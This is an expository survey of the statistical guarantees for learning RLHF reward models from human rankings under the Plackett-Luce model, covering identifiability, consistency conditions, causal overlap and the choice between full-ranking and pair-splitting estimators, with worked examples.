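# Statistical guarantees for learning reward models from human rankings under the Plackett-Luce model

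## Rewards, rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), meant to measure how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers further train a language model to produce responses that score higher on this measure. Nobody knows how to write such a function by hand for open-ended requests, but people can usually tell which of several responses they prefer, so developers collect comparisons or rankings from people and fit the function to them.

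Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how hidden rewards produce visible rankings. For rankings of any length, the usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1959) and the statistician Robin Plackett (1975). Under this assumption, one can prove whether the fitted rewards approach the true ones as rankings accumulate, and how fast. It is harder to determine whether a language model trained on the fitted rewards also achieves high true rewards. Much of the theory covers only rankings of two responses, so for each theorem it matters whether the proof also covers longer rankings.

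### How a reward model is made

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then assembled about 33,000 prompts, sampled several responses to each from their models, and asked contractors from a team of about 40 to rank between 4 and 9 responses at a time. In the theory, K is the number of responses in each ranking and n is the number of rankings.

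The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and had the network output a single number, or score, instead. They adjusted the parameters until the scores fitted the contractors' preferences. Finally, they trained the language model, now called the policy, to write responses with high scores. A policy is a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A penalty kept the policy close to the model it started from.

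That last step can turn a small error in the reward model into a large one in the policy. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap between the rewards of two responses can move a lot of probability from one to the other, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings to save labour. One ranking of K responses gives the order of K(K-1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. They then trained on those pairs rather than on the probability of the whole ranking, which gives a different estimator. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a usable model of rankings has to be probabilistic. It should make the better response more likely to come first, but not certain to.

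RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a language model further after its initial training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, and describes its role as mostly shaping style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. The preference data are mainly pairwise comparisons, which remain common, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice. When annotators grade how strongly they prefer one response, developers commonly keep only which response was preferred. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often convert the ranking to pairs, as OpenAI did. AI judges now supply many of the labels too, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories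 still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Preference data are also used to evaluate models, as on the public site Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two models.

Some developers still use whole rankings. The developers of Starling, an early family of open models, fitted their reward model with the Plackett-Luce probability of the full ranking. A pair is a ranking with K = 2, so a theorem for rankings also covers pairwise data, but a theorem for pairs does not cover rankings in general.

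### Ranking as repeated choice

Give each response a weight w = exp(r(x, y)), which is always positive and grows with the reward. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that a person presented with K responses ranks them in the order y1, y2, …, yK is

P(y1, y2, …, yK | x) = w1/(w1 + w2 + … + wK) × w2/(w2 + … + wK) × … × w(K-1)/(w(K-1) + wK).

The formula, read from left to right, describes a person building the ranking one choice at a time. The person first picks a favourite from all K responses, each with a chance proportional to its weight. The person then picks from the remaining responses by the same rule, and continues until only one is left. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also describes the model as a sequence of softmax choices. In machine learning, softmax means exponentiating the scores and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all.

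With K = 2 there is only one choice to make, and a single factor remains:

P(y1 beats y2 | x) = w1/(w1 + w2) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(x, y1) - r(x, y2)))) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) - r(x, y2)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Most reward models rely on it. The sigmoid function turns any difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, because adding the same number to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels.

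OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two people who judge the same pair independently agree that often when the rewards differ by about 1.6. This gives only a rough sense of the scale of rewards, because real pairs are a mixture of easy and hard ones.

For example, suppose a prompt has three responses a, b and c with weights 2, 1 and 1, so that a has reward log 2, about 0.69, and the others have reward 0. The probability of being picked first is 2/4 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. If b is picked first, a and c remain with weights 2 and 1, so a is picked next with probability 2/3.

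| Ranking, best first | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abc | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| acb | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| bac | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| cab | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| bca | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| cba | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

Response a ranks above b in three of the six rankings, abc, acb and cab, which together have probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same 2/3 when a and b are compared alone. Removing c from a ranking of three therefore leaves the same distribution as if the person had never seen c. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) call this property context independence in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*.

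The formula satisfies a stronger condition, Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds of choosing one response over another to be the same whatever other responses are available. In the example, the odds of a against b are 2 to 1 both when c is present (1/2 against 1/4) and when it is absent (2/3 against 1/3). Conversely, if the axiom holds and every choice probability is positive, the probabilities must follow the formula. We can find the weights by giving one response, say c, a weight of 1 and giving every other response a weight equal to its odds against c. These weights reproduce the choice probabilities in every subset.

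The axiom concerns single choices. Extending it to rankings requires also assuming that a ranking amounts to K-1 independent choices made from the top down, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) makes explicit. People sometimes behave in ways that violate these two assumptions.

### The same model as noisy scores

The same probabilities also arise without a sequence of choices. Suppose a person reads the responses, forms an impression of each equal to its true reward plus a random error, and ranks the responses from highest impression to lowest. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error below g is exp(-exp(-g)), the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. John Yellott proved this equivalence in 1977, and Li and colleagues build their more general ranking models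 on it.

The reason is easiest to see by treating the ranking as a race. Let u be the noisy impression of a response and exp(-u) its finishing time, so that the best impression finishes first. This time exceeds t with probability exp(-wt), where w is again exp(r(x, y)), so it is exponentially distributed with rate w. Among several such times, the probability that a given one is shortest is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. Exponential times are also memoryless, so once the first response finishes, the remaining times of the others have the same distributions as before. The same argument then gives the second factor, and so on down the ranking.

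Other error distributions give other models. Gaussian errors, for instance, lead to the multinomial probit model, whose choice probabilities have no closed form, as *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) notes. Gumbel errors are appealing largely because they are convenient, but the Plackett-Luce model also requires them. *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) restates Yellott's result that sorted scores with independent errors follow Plackett-Luce if and only if the errors are Gumbel with a common scale.

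That uniqueness holds only for rankings of at least three responses. Flipping the sign of every Gumbel error leaves the pairwise probabilities unchanged, because the difference of two such errors is symmetric, but it changes the probabilities of rankings of three. The flipped model describes someone who ranks from the bottom up, discarding the worst response first. In the running example, it puts a last with probability 1/5, compared with 1/6 under the Plackett-Luce model, although a beats b with probability 2/3 under both. No amount of pairwise data can distinguish the two models, so fitting whole rankings requires an assumption that fitting pairs does not.

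### Linear rewards

The theory needs some restriction on the reward function, because with finitely many rankings one cannot learn an arbitrary number for every possible text. The most common restriction is the linear reward

r(x, y) = theta · phi(x, y),

where phi(x, y) is a known list of d features of the prompt and response, and theta is an unknown list of d parameters. In the running example one feature would be enough: let phi equal 1 for a and 0 for b and c, and let theta be log 2. At the other extreme each response gets a feature of its own, and the d parameters are simply the rewards.

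A typical reward model for language models, as Lambert describes it, runs the prompt and response through a network, takes the internal state at the last token (roughly, the last word), and applies one linear layer to get the score. If phi is that internal state and theta is the layer's weights, this is the linear reward in the formula above. When the rest of the network is frozen, phi is known and only theta has to be learned. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) set up their theorems this way in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, though they acknowledge that OpenAI trained the features phi along with the last layer. A theorem about linear rewards therefore strictly covers only training the last layer of a frozen network. It also assumes that the true reward is linear in phi, which nobody can check directly.

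The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the theta under which the observed rankings are most probable. A linear reward makes this easier because the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability is then a convex function of theta, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Theorists also need a bound B on the size of theta, which caps the reward differences when the features are of limited size. Without this cap, there may be no finite estimate. For example, if a beats b with probability 2/3, it wins five comparisons out of five with probability 32/243, about 13%. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated reward difference goes to infinity.

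### What a guarantee can promise

"The estimator works" can mean several things. Suppose a's reward exceeds b's by log 2, and people compare only a and b, n times. The maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference is then the logarithm of the ratio of a's wins to its losses.

An estimator is *consistent* if its estimate approaches the truth as n grows. The estimator here is consistent because the share of wins approaches 2/3. Consistency does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence, so a consistent estimator can still be useless at any practical n.

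The *asymptotic variance* measures the spread of the estimate when n is large. For this pair it is 4.5/n, so the typical error is about 0.21 after 100 comparisons and 0.021 after 10,000. It is the natural measure for comparing two consistent estimators, and Zhu and colleagues use it for rankings. But it describes the estimate only in the limit, and we can't tell from it how large n must be for the approximation to be accurate.

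A *high-probability error bound* holds at a stated, finite n and has the form "with probability at least 1 - delta, the error is at most a given amount", usually with loose or unspecified constants. For linear rewards and pairs, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks like the square root of (d + log(1/delta))/n. Their error measure gives less weight to directions in which the data carry little information, and this matters a great deal when the learned reward is then used to train a policy.

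All of these concern one particular method. A *minimax lower bound* is an amount of error that every estimator must meet or exceed on at least one problem in the class. When it matches the error bound of a known method, no other method can have a better worst-case rate. Problems that arise in practice may be much easier than the worst case.

The remaining guarantees concern the *suboptimality* of a policy, which is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. Suboptimality can be small even when the reward error is not. After 100 comparisons of a and b, the estimated reward difference is typically off by 0.21, yet a policy that picks the response with the higher estimate chooses the worse one in less than one in a thousand repetitions of the experiment. In the rest, its suboptimality is zero. Suboptimality can also be large when the reward error is small on average,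 because the policy may choose a single response whose reward is badly overestimated.

*Regret* is the sum of such shortfalls during learning. It rises by log 2 each time the learner serves b when it could have served a. A learner that compares a with b forever will estimate their rewards very accurately, but its regret will grow without bound.

### Data fixed beforehand and data chosen along the way

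Regret makes sense only for a learner that can influence what happens next. In the *offline* setting it cannot, because the prompts, responses and rankings have already been collected. If the best response to a prompt never appeared in a comparison, no fitting method can supply the missing information without an assumption, such as linearity, that links that response to ones that did appear. In the *online* setting, the learner chooses which responses people compare, and can use earlier answers to pick the comparisons it is least certain about. The comparisons then depend on earlier answers, so proofs can no longer treat them as independent draws.

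Actual projects fall somewhere between the two. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which is close to the offline setting, but they also collected some from later policies and noted that the cycle can be repeated indefinitely. Lambert describes data contracts under which labels arrive in weekly batches, and developers prefer to have labelers compare responses from a recent version of the model in training. The comparisons within a batch are fixed, but developers choose each new batch based on what they have learned from earlier ones.

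## What rankings can and cannot identify

Some facts about the reward cannot be learned from any number of rankings. If two reward functions give every ranking in the data the same probability, no estimator can tell which one is true, even with unlimited data. A quantity is *identified* if different values of it always lead to different distributions of data. Only identified quantities can have a consistent estimator.

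### A constant for each prompt

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt x to the reward of every response to that prompt leaves all ranking probabilities unchanged. It multiplies each response's weight by exp(c(x)), which cancels from each factor of the Plackett-Luce formula, just as it does for pairs. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next because each ranking involves only one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) state this invariance as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* and prove it for rankings.

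Under the Plackett-Luce model, the reward of one response minus the reward of another equals the log odds that the first beats the second. If people compare every pair of responses to a prompt x, these odds determine the rewards up to a constant c(x) that is the same for every response.

This ambiguity does not affect which response is best for a prompt, because raising every score by the same amount preserves their order. It does not affect suboptimality either, because the expected rewards of the best and learned policies rise by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The optimal policy gives response y a probability proportional to pi_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/beta), where pi_ref is the reference policy and beta is the strength of the penalty, so the constant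 cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

Their training method, direct preference optimization, uses this freedom. They choose c(x) so that pi_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/beta) sums to 1 over all responses y, which makes the reward equal to beta times log(pi(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x)), where pi is the optimal policy. Developers can then fit the policy directly to preferences without a separate reward model. In the running example with weights 2, 1 and 1, if beta = 1 and the reference policy picks each response with probability 1/3, the optimal policy picks a with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each. The rewards become log 1.5, about 0.41, for a and log 0.75, about -0.29, for b and c, so the difference between a and either of the others is still log 2.

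The constant rules out comparing scores across prompts. A legal answer that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1, and developers cannot use average scores to find the prompts a model handles badly. Rankings that mixed responses to different prompts would remove this obstacle, and Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend to such rankings.

Rankings identify the scale of the rewards only because the model fixes the amount of noise. If choices depended on r(x, y)/tau, with an unknown temperature tau, the data would determine that ratio but not r itself. Zhu and colleagues set tau to 1. A wrong tau would not change which response is best, but it would change how strongly a given beta constrains the policy.

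### Separate scores and the comparison graph

Suppose each response to a single prompt has its own score, with no features linking the responses. The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two that appear together in a ranking. A ranking of K responses therefore connects every pair of them.

Suppose people compare a with b, and c with d, but never compare across these two groups. Even if we knew exactly that a beats b two times in three and c beats d three times in four, adding 100 to the scores of both c and d would change neither probability. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the gap between the groups, or whether a or c is the best response. Unlike the per-prompt constant, this ambiguity matters for the policy.

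One pair of responses, one from each group, is enough to identify the score differences between the groups if people compare that pair often enough. If a beats b with probability 2/3 and b beats c with probability 3/4, the score differences are log 2 and log 3. They add up to log 6, so a would beat c with probability 6/7 even though nobody has compared the two. A chain of m - 1 pairs therefore identifies every score difference among m responses, and two long rankings need to share only one response for their scores to be comparable. However, the prediction for a and c depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry model, and errors in the estimated differences add up along a long chain.

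A ranking never includes responses to different prompts, so the graph has at least one separate part for each prompt. The constants c(x) are the unknown offsets between the rewards in these parts.

### When no finite estimate exists

A connected graph is enough for identification with unlimited data, but with finite data the maximum likelihood estimate can still be infinite. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, credits the condition that rules this out to Lester Ford, who published it in 1957. The condition is that however we split the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, every response must be reachable from every other by following arrows.

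If group A won every comparison against group B, adding the same amount t to all the scores in A would leave the probabilities within each group unchanged and make every observed win of A over B more probable. The likelihood would therefore keep rising as t grew and have no maximum. Hunter proves that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a finite estimate. Once we fix one score to remove the constant, uniqueness needs only a connected graph. Both results hold for rankings, where a response "beats" every response below it in the same ranking.

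The condition often fails in small samples. A response that wins 90% of its comparisons on average has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, of winning all of the first 10. Its estimated score is then infinite, although the true score difference is only log 9, about 2.2. For one pair, this soon becomes unlikely, and the chance of winning all of the first 100 comparisons is about 1 in 38,000. But a dataset with many responses, each compared only a few times, will almost certainly contain some that won every comparison. If a prompt has only one ranking, the estimate for separate scores is never finite, because the top response has beaten all the others.

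Hunter fitted the model to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season after removing four of the 87 drivers, who had finished last in every race they entered and so had no finite estimate. Even finite estimates can be poor. Among the remaining drivers, one who entered a single race and finished fourth got a score of 4.15, while one who entered all 36 and finished about twelfth on average got 2.08. Hunter also warns against treating the usual standard errors as the true standard deviations of the estimates, since each estimate has some chance of being infinite.

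Theorems bound the parameters by a constant B, so when one response wins every comparison with another, the estimate lies on the edge of the allowed set. For example, if the bound allows score differences up to 4, a response that wins all ten comparisons gets a difference of 4, which reflects the bound more than the data.

### Linear rewards and the null space of Sigma

With a linear reward, each comparison depends on theta only through the feature difference between the two responses, delta = phi(x, y1) - phi(x, y2). Under the Bradley-Terry model, y1 wins with probability sigmoid(theta · delta). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that fitting the reward is then logistic regression on feature differences, and that pairwise data identify only the directions of theta that affect reward differences.

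The data covariance Sigma records which directions these are. It is the average of the matrices delta delta^T over the compared pairs, where a ranking contributes all K(K-1)/2 of its pairs. For any vector v,

v^T Sigma v = average of (v · delta)^2.

If v · delta = 0 for every compared pair, theta and theta + v give all the observed comparisons the same probabilities, so the data cannot distinguish them. The set of all such v is the null space of Sigma. If it contains only the zero vector, Sigma is invertible and the data identify theta completely.

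*Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives an example with two cars and two customers. On normalised scales, the first car has a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.2, and the second has a price of 1 and a fuel economy of 0.5. In reward-model terms, the customer is the prompt, the car is the response, and the reward is the customer's income times (theta1 × price + theta2 × economy). The parameter vectors (-1, 8/3) and (1, 0) give exactly the same preferences for both customers, although a higher price lowers the reward under the first vector and raises it under the second. The more expensive car is also the more economical one, so the two effects cannot be separated. Zhao and colleagues observe that this is not a problem if a manufacturer only wants to predict new customers' choices between these two cars. But if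 the manufacturer adds a car with a price of 0.8 and an economy of 0.2, the predictions differ. For a customer with income 1, the new car has a 45% chance of beating the first car under (-1, 8/3) and a 55% chance under (1, 0).

We can predict a new comparison from the data if and only if the difference between its two items' features is a linear combination of the feature differences between items already compared. Otherwise, moving the reward parameters along some null direction changes the prediction without changing the probabilities of the observed rankings.

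This rule also shows how prompts share information. Suppose the first feature records whether a response cites a source and the second whether it is concise. On one prompt, people compare responses that differ only in citing a source, and the response that cites one wins with probability 2/3. On another, they compare responses that differ only in conciseness, and the concise one wins with probability 3/4. Neither prompt alone identifies theta, but together they give theta = (log 2, log 3). On a third prompt with no data, a response that cites a source but is not concise should therefore beat a concise response that cites none with probability 2/5. If each prompt had its own separate scores, we would know nothing about the third. The prediction assumes that the two features have the same effect on every prompt.

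Real reward models have far more features, such as the 4,096 that Liu, Shi and Sun list for LLaMA 7B, an open language model. With 4,000 comparisons, at least 96 dimensions of theta would be unidentified. The estimate would also be infinite whenever the 4,000 feature differences were linearly independent, because some vector v would then satisfy v · delta = 1 for every winner-minus-loser difference delta, and adding ever larger multiples of v to theta would keep raising the likelihood. Under the linear counterpart of Ford's condition, no finite estimate exists if some v scores every response at least as high as those people ranked below it, and at least one strictly higher.

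### Why a sum-to-zero constraint is not enough

Zhu and colleagues require the entries of theta to sum to zero for identifiability. This works when there is a single prompt and each response has its own score. Each response then has a feature vector with a single 1 in its own position, and Sigma is, up to a scaling factor, the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph. The null space of a Laplacian has one dimension for each connected part of the graph. If the graph is connected, the null space consists of the vectors whose entries are all equal. Adding one of these vectors to theta adds the same constant to every score, and the constraint selects one version of the scores without changing any reward difference. With several prompts, each prompt needs its own constraint.

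With general features, however, moving along a null direction can change the reward differences between responses that people have not yet compared. In the car example, only theta = (4, -4) both fits the data and sums to zero. It gives the car priced at 0.8 a 69% chance of beating the first one, but this figure depends on the sum-to-zero constraint, and nothing in the data supports it.

The constraint can also exclude the true theta. Suppose every compared pair differs by (1, 1), because the responses that cite a source are always also the concise ones. The data then identify only theta1 + theta2. If the responses with both features win two times in three, the sum is log 2, and no theta that fits the data can satisfy the constraint. When Sigma is invertible, there is no ambiguity for the constraint to remove. In the example with two prompts, it would only rule out the correct answer, (log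 2, log 3).

An unidentified weight is harmless when its feature has the same value for all responses to a prompt. Zhu and colleagues give an example with feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), in which the first weight is unidentified but never affects a choice. One can fix such weights at any value, but should treat every other null direction as a real gap in the data.

### Conditions for consistency

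For linear rewards, the following conditions together are sufficient for the maximum likelihood estimator to be consistent:

- The rankings are independent and follow the Plackett-Luce model with a linear reward.
- The features are bounded, and the true theta lies within a known bound.
- As n grows, the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma stays above some positive number.
- Which responses people rank does not depend on the random part of their judgements.

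The expected log-likelihood is highest at the true theta. Any other theta that reached the same value would have to give every ranking the same probability as the true theta does, and so produce the same reward differences on the compared responses. This is impossible if Sigma is invertible. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expectation over the whole bounded set, so its maximiser approaches the true theta. If Sigma is singular, the same argument still shows that reward differences converge along directions in the data, but they need not converge along directions in the null space.

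Zhao and colleagues prove consistency for rankings with features, including rankings in which people order only their top few choices. If the model is identifiable, then under mild further assumptions the average error shrinks to zero. Daniel McFadden's 1973 proof covered single choices and assumed that people with the same features choose repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues do not need this assumption, which matters because most prompts in a preference dataset appear only once. They also found that an identifiability result published in 2018 was wrong because it left out conditions on the rank of the feature matrices.

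When each response has its own score, the estimates can be consistent only if the set of responses is fixed, the comparison graph is connected, and the number of rankings comparing linked responses keeps growing. Adding new prompts, each with its own responses and one ranking, increases n without improving the estimate of any individual score.

### Overlap in the causal sense

These conditions take for granted that the people who judged a comparison answer as anyone else would. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, drop this assumption and treat reward learning as a problem of causal inference. They want to know which response a person would prefer if shown any prompt and any two responses, including texts that nobody has seen. Their results are proved for pairs, and they use three assumptions:

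- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the preference the person would have for the pair shown. This has nothing to do with the consistency of an estimator.
- *Unconfoundedness*: what a person would prefer is independent of which prompt and responses that person gets to judge.
- *Positivity*: every combination of a prompt and two responses has a positive chance of appearing in the data.

Under these assumptions, the observed preference rate for a pair equals the rate we would see if we assigned the pair at random. Applying the inverse sigmoid to that rate gives the reward difference. The reward itself is still identified only up to an additive function of the prompt.

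Unconfoundedness fails easily when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose 80% of experts and 30% of other people prefer the technical answer to some question. If experts make up 90% of the people who ask it, the technical answer will be preferred in 75% of the data, compared with 55% in a population that is half experts. More data from the same source would not correct this, even with a connected graph and an invertible Sigma.

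Positivity cannot literally hold for text, since almost all possible responses never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a weaker condition, latent positivity, which assumes that a set of latent features, such as topic, truthfulness and conciseness, captures everything that affects the reward. Then only each combination of feature values needs a positive chance of appearing, and one can predict preferences for new texts from old ones with the same features. In practice, a model has to learn these features from the data and may learn the wrong ones.

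The examples above show how positivity, connectivity and an invertible Sigma come apart:

| Data | Connected graph | Theta identified | Positivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores, with a compared only to b and b only to c | Yes | Yes, up to a constant | No, a never meets c |
| Two cars, each customer compares both | Yes, for each customer | No | Yes, for these cars |
| Source citation and conciseness compared on different prompts | No, the third prompt has no data | Yes | No |

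The differences come from how much each approach assumes about the reward. Positivity assumes no particular form for the reward, so the data must contain every comparison. With connectivity, the Bradley-Terry model can fill in missing comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If Sigma is invertible, linearity can also fill them in across prompts. Even latent positivity fails in the last row, because no pair in the data compares a response that only has a source with one that is only concise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for identification.

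Another experiment tested what happens when overlap is weak but not absent. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for following instructions, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two ratings. Preferences were generated from a known weighted sum of the ratings, and Bradley-Terry reward models were trained on subsets in which the ratings had different correlations. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on examples with negatively correlated ratings fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would hardly notice the problem. Positivity technically held, so unlimited data would have solved the problem. Accuracy fell because the training data contained too little information about some combinations of the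 two ratings.

In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar removed the overlap entirely by using a dataset in which some people judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each group on its own kind of prompt. They trained three reward models and tested how well each predicted one group's preferences on the other group's prompts, using synthetic labels as the correct answers. All three scored just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Mixing the prompts between the groups in the training data improved all three, and the model designed to ignore the link between group and prompt type improved the most. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying the features when collecting data, since changes to the model can help only to a limited extent.

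### Using a reward that the data do not identify

More data can resolve the ambiguity, and often a few well-chosen comparisons are enough. Without them, we can still measure how much the ambiguity matters for a given purpose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set, which contains all rewards consistent with the feedback. Most existing methods pick one reward from this set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output whose loss is smallest under the worst reward in the set. That worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose. When the purpose is choosing responses, not knowing the per-prompt constant leads to a worst-case loss of zero, because every reward in the feasible set leads to the same choice.

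Rankings cannot identify the difference between a's score and c's if nobody compared the group containing a and b with the group containing c and d. Suppose a beats b with probability 2/3, c beats d with probability 3/4, and all scores lie between 0 and 2. Then a's score is at least log 2 and c's is at least log 3, so a's score minus c's lies between -1.31 and 0.90. Estimating this difference by the midpoint, -0.20, minimizes the worst-case error, which is 1.10. Always picking c risks a loss of up to 0.90, compared with 1.31 for always picking a. Picking c 59% of the time and a otherwise limits the expected loss to 0.53. These figures all depend on the assumed range of scores, without which the worst-case loss would be infinite.

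Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their approach with a simulated driver on a small road, whose preferences they infer from six pieces of feedback. They estimate how much better one driving policy is than another, where the true difference is 0.39. Across the feasible rewards, this difference ranges from -0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, has a worst-case error of 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by about 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback does not determine which policy is better.

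The guarantees on how much data and computation the algorithm needs are proved only for demonstrations and noiseless comparisons, in environments with finitely many states and actions. They do not cover noisy Plackett-Luce rankings, for which the feasible set itself must be estimated. The general framework does allow Bradley-Terry comparisons whose probabilities are known exactly, as they would be with unlimited data.

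## Using whole rankings or splitting them into pairs

A developer can fit a reward model to rankings of K responses in two main ways, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes both. The full-ranking estimator maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking. The pair-splitting estimator splits each ranking into all K(K-1)/2 pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If people rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, both estimators are consistent, and the full-ranking estimator is only slightly more accurate for short rankings of similar responses. Some other ways of splitting rankings produce estimates that converge to the wrong rewards.

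### The two loss functions

Number the responses in a ranking from best to worst, y1 to yK, and write rj for r(x, yj). The full-ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability:

full-ranking loss = sum over j = 1, …, K-1 of [log(exp(rj) + … + exp(rK)) - rj].

The pair loss adds up the Bradley-Terry losses of all the pairs:

pair loss = sum over all j < k of log(1 + exp(-(rj - rk))).

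Each estimator chooses the theta that minimises its loss summed over the n rankings. With K = 2 the two losses are identical.

With longer rankings the two methods differ, because the pairs from one ranking are dependent. A ranking that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. In the running example, where a, b and c have weights 2, 1 and 1, the ranking abc has probability 1/4. The pair loss replaces this with the product of the three pair probabilities, 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9. These products add up to only 7/9 over all six rankings. The remaining 2/9 is the probability that three independent comparisons would form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, which no ranking can contain.

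So the pair loss is based on a wrong model of the whole ranking. Statisticians call this kind of loss a composite marginal likelihood because it multiplies the probabilities of separate events as if they were independent. Zhao and Xia (2018) analyse a family of such estimators for rankings in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*.

### Why splitting into all pairs works

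The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are dependent. The expected pair loss therefore depends only on the probability of each pair taken by itself, and under the Plackett-Luce model that probability is exactly the Bradley-Terry one, whatever other responses are in the ranking. Call it p*. If some theta predicts probability p for the pair, its expected loss there is

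-p* log p - (1 - p*) log(1 - p),

which is smallest at p = p*. The true theta gives p = p* for every pair at once, so it minimises the total. Zhu and colleagues prove this for rankings, and their argument also covers reward functions that are not linear. For linear rewards, the estimator is therefore consistent under the same conditions as before, including an invertible Sigma. The dependence between pairs changes how widely the estimate scatters around the truth but not where it ends up.

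When each response has its own score, setting the derivative of the pair-splitting loss to zero gives one equation per response, which sets that response's observed number of pairwise wins equal to the expected number under the fitted model. The estimator therefore uses only these win counts from the rankings. The full-ranking estimator also uses which responses were still available at each pick.

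Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, similarly interpret the estimators as matching observed ranks to expected ones. They prove that, when each response has its own score, the full-ranking estimator, the pair-splitting estimator and one that uses only people's top choices are all consistent and asymptotically normal as the number of responses grows. The rankings can have different lengths, and some responses can appear much more often than others.

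### Splits that give the wrong answer

A developer might keep only some of the pairs, such as neighbours in the ranking or the best and worst responses. Whether this is safe depends on which pairs are kept. In the running example, the rankings abc and acb each have probability 1/4, bac and cab each have 1/6, and bca and cba each have 1/12. The true odds of a over b are 2 to 1.

| Pairs kept | Probability of recording a over b | Probability of recording b over a | Odds |
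| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | abc, acb, cab: 2/3 | bac, bca, cba: 1/3 | 2 |
| Winner against each loser | abc, acb: 1/2 | bac, bca: 1/4 | 2 |
| Adjacent pairs | abc, cab: 5/12 | bac, cba: 1/4 | 5/3 |
| Best against worst | acb: 1/4 | bca: 1/12 | 3 |

Responses b and c have the same weight, so a has the same odds against each, and b and c have even odds against each other. A Bradley-Terry model with weights 5/3, 1 and 1 therefore fits the adjacent pairs perfectly. With more data, the developer becomes more confident in an estimate that converges to those weights instead of the true weights of 2, 1 and 1. If the developer uses only the pair of best against worst, the estimate converges to 3, 1 and 1.

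Comparing only second place with third gives the correct odds of 2, while comparing only first with second gives 3/2 and comparing only first with third gives 3. The errors in these last two comparisons cancel when both are included, which is why comparing the winner with each loser works.

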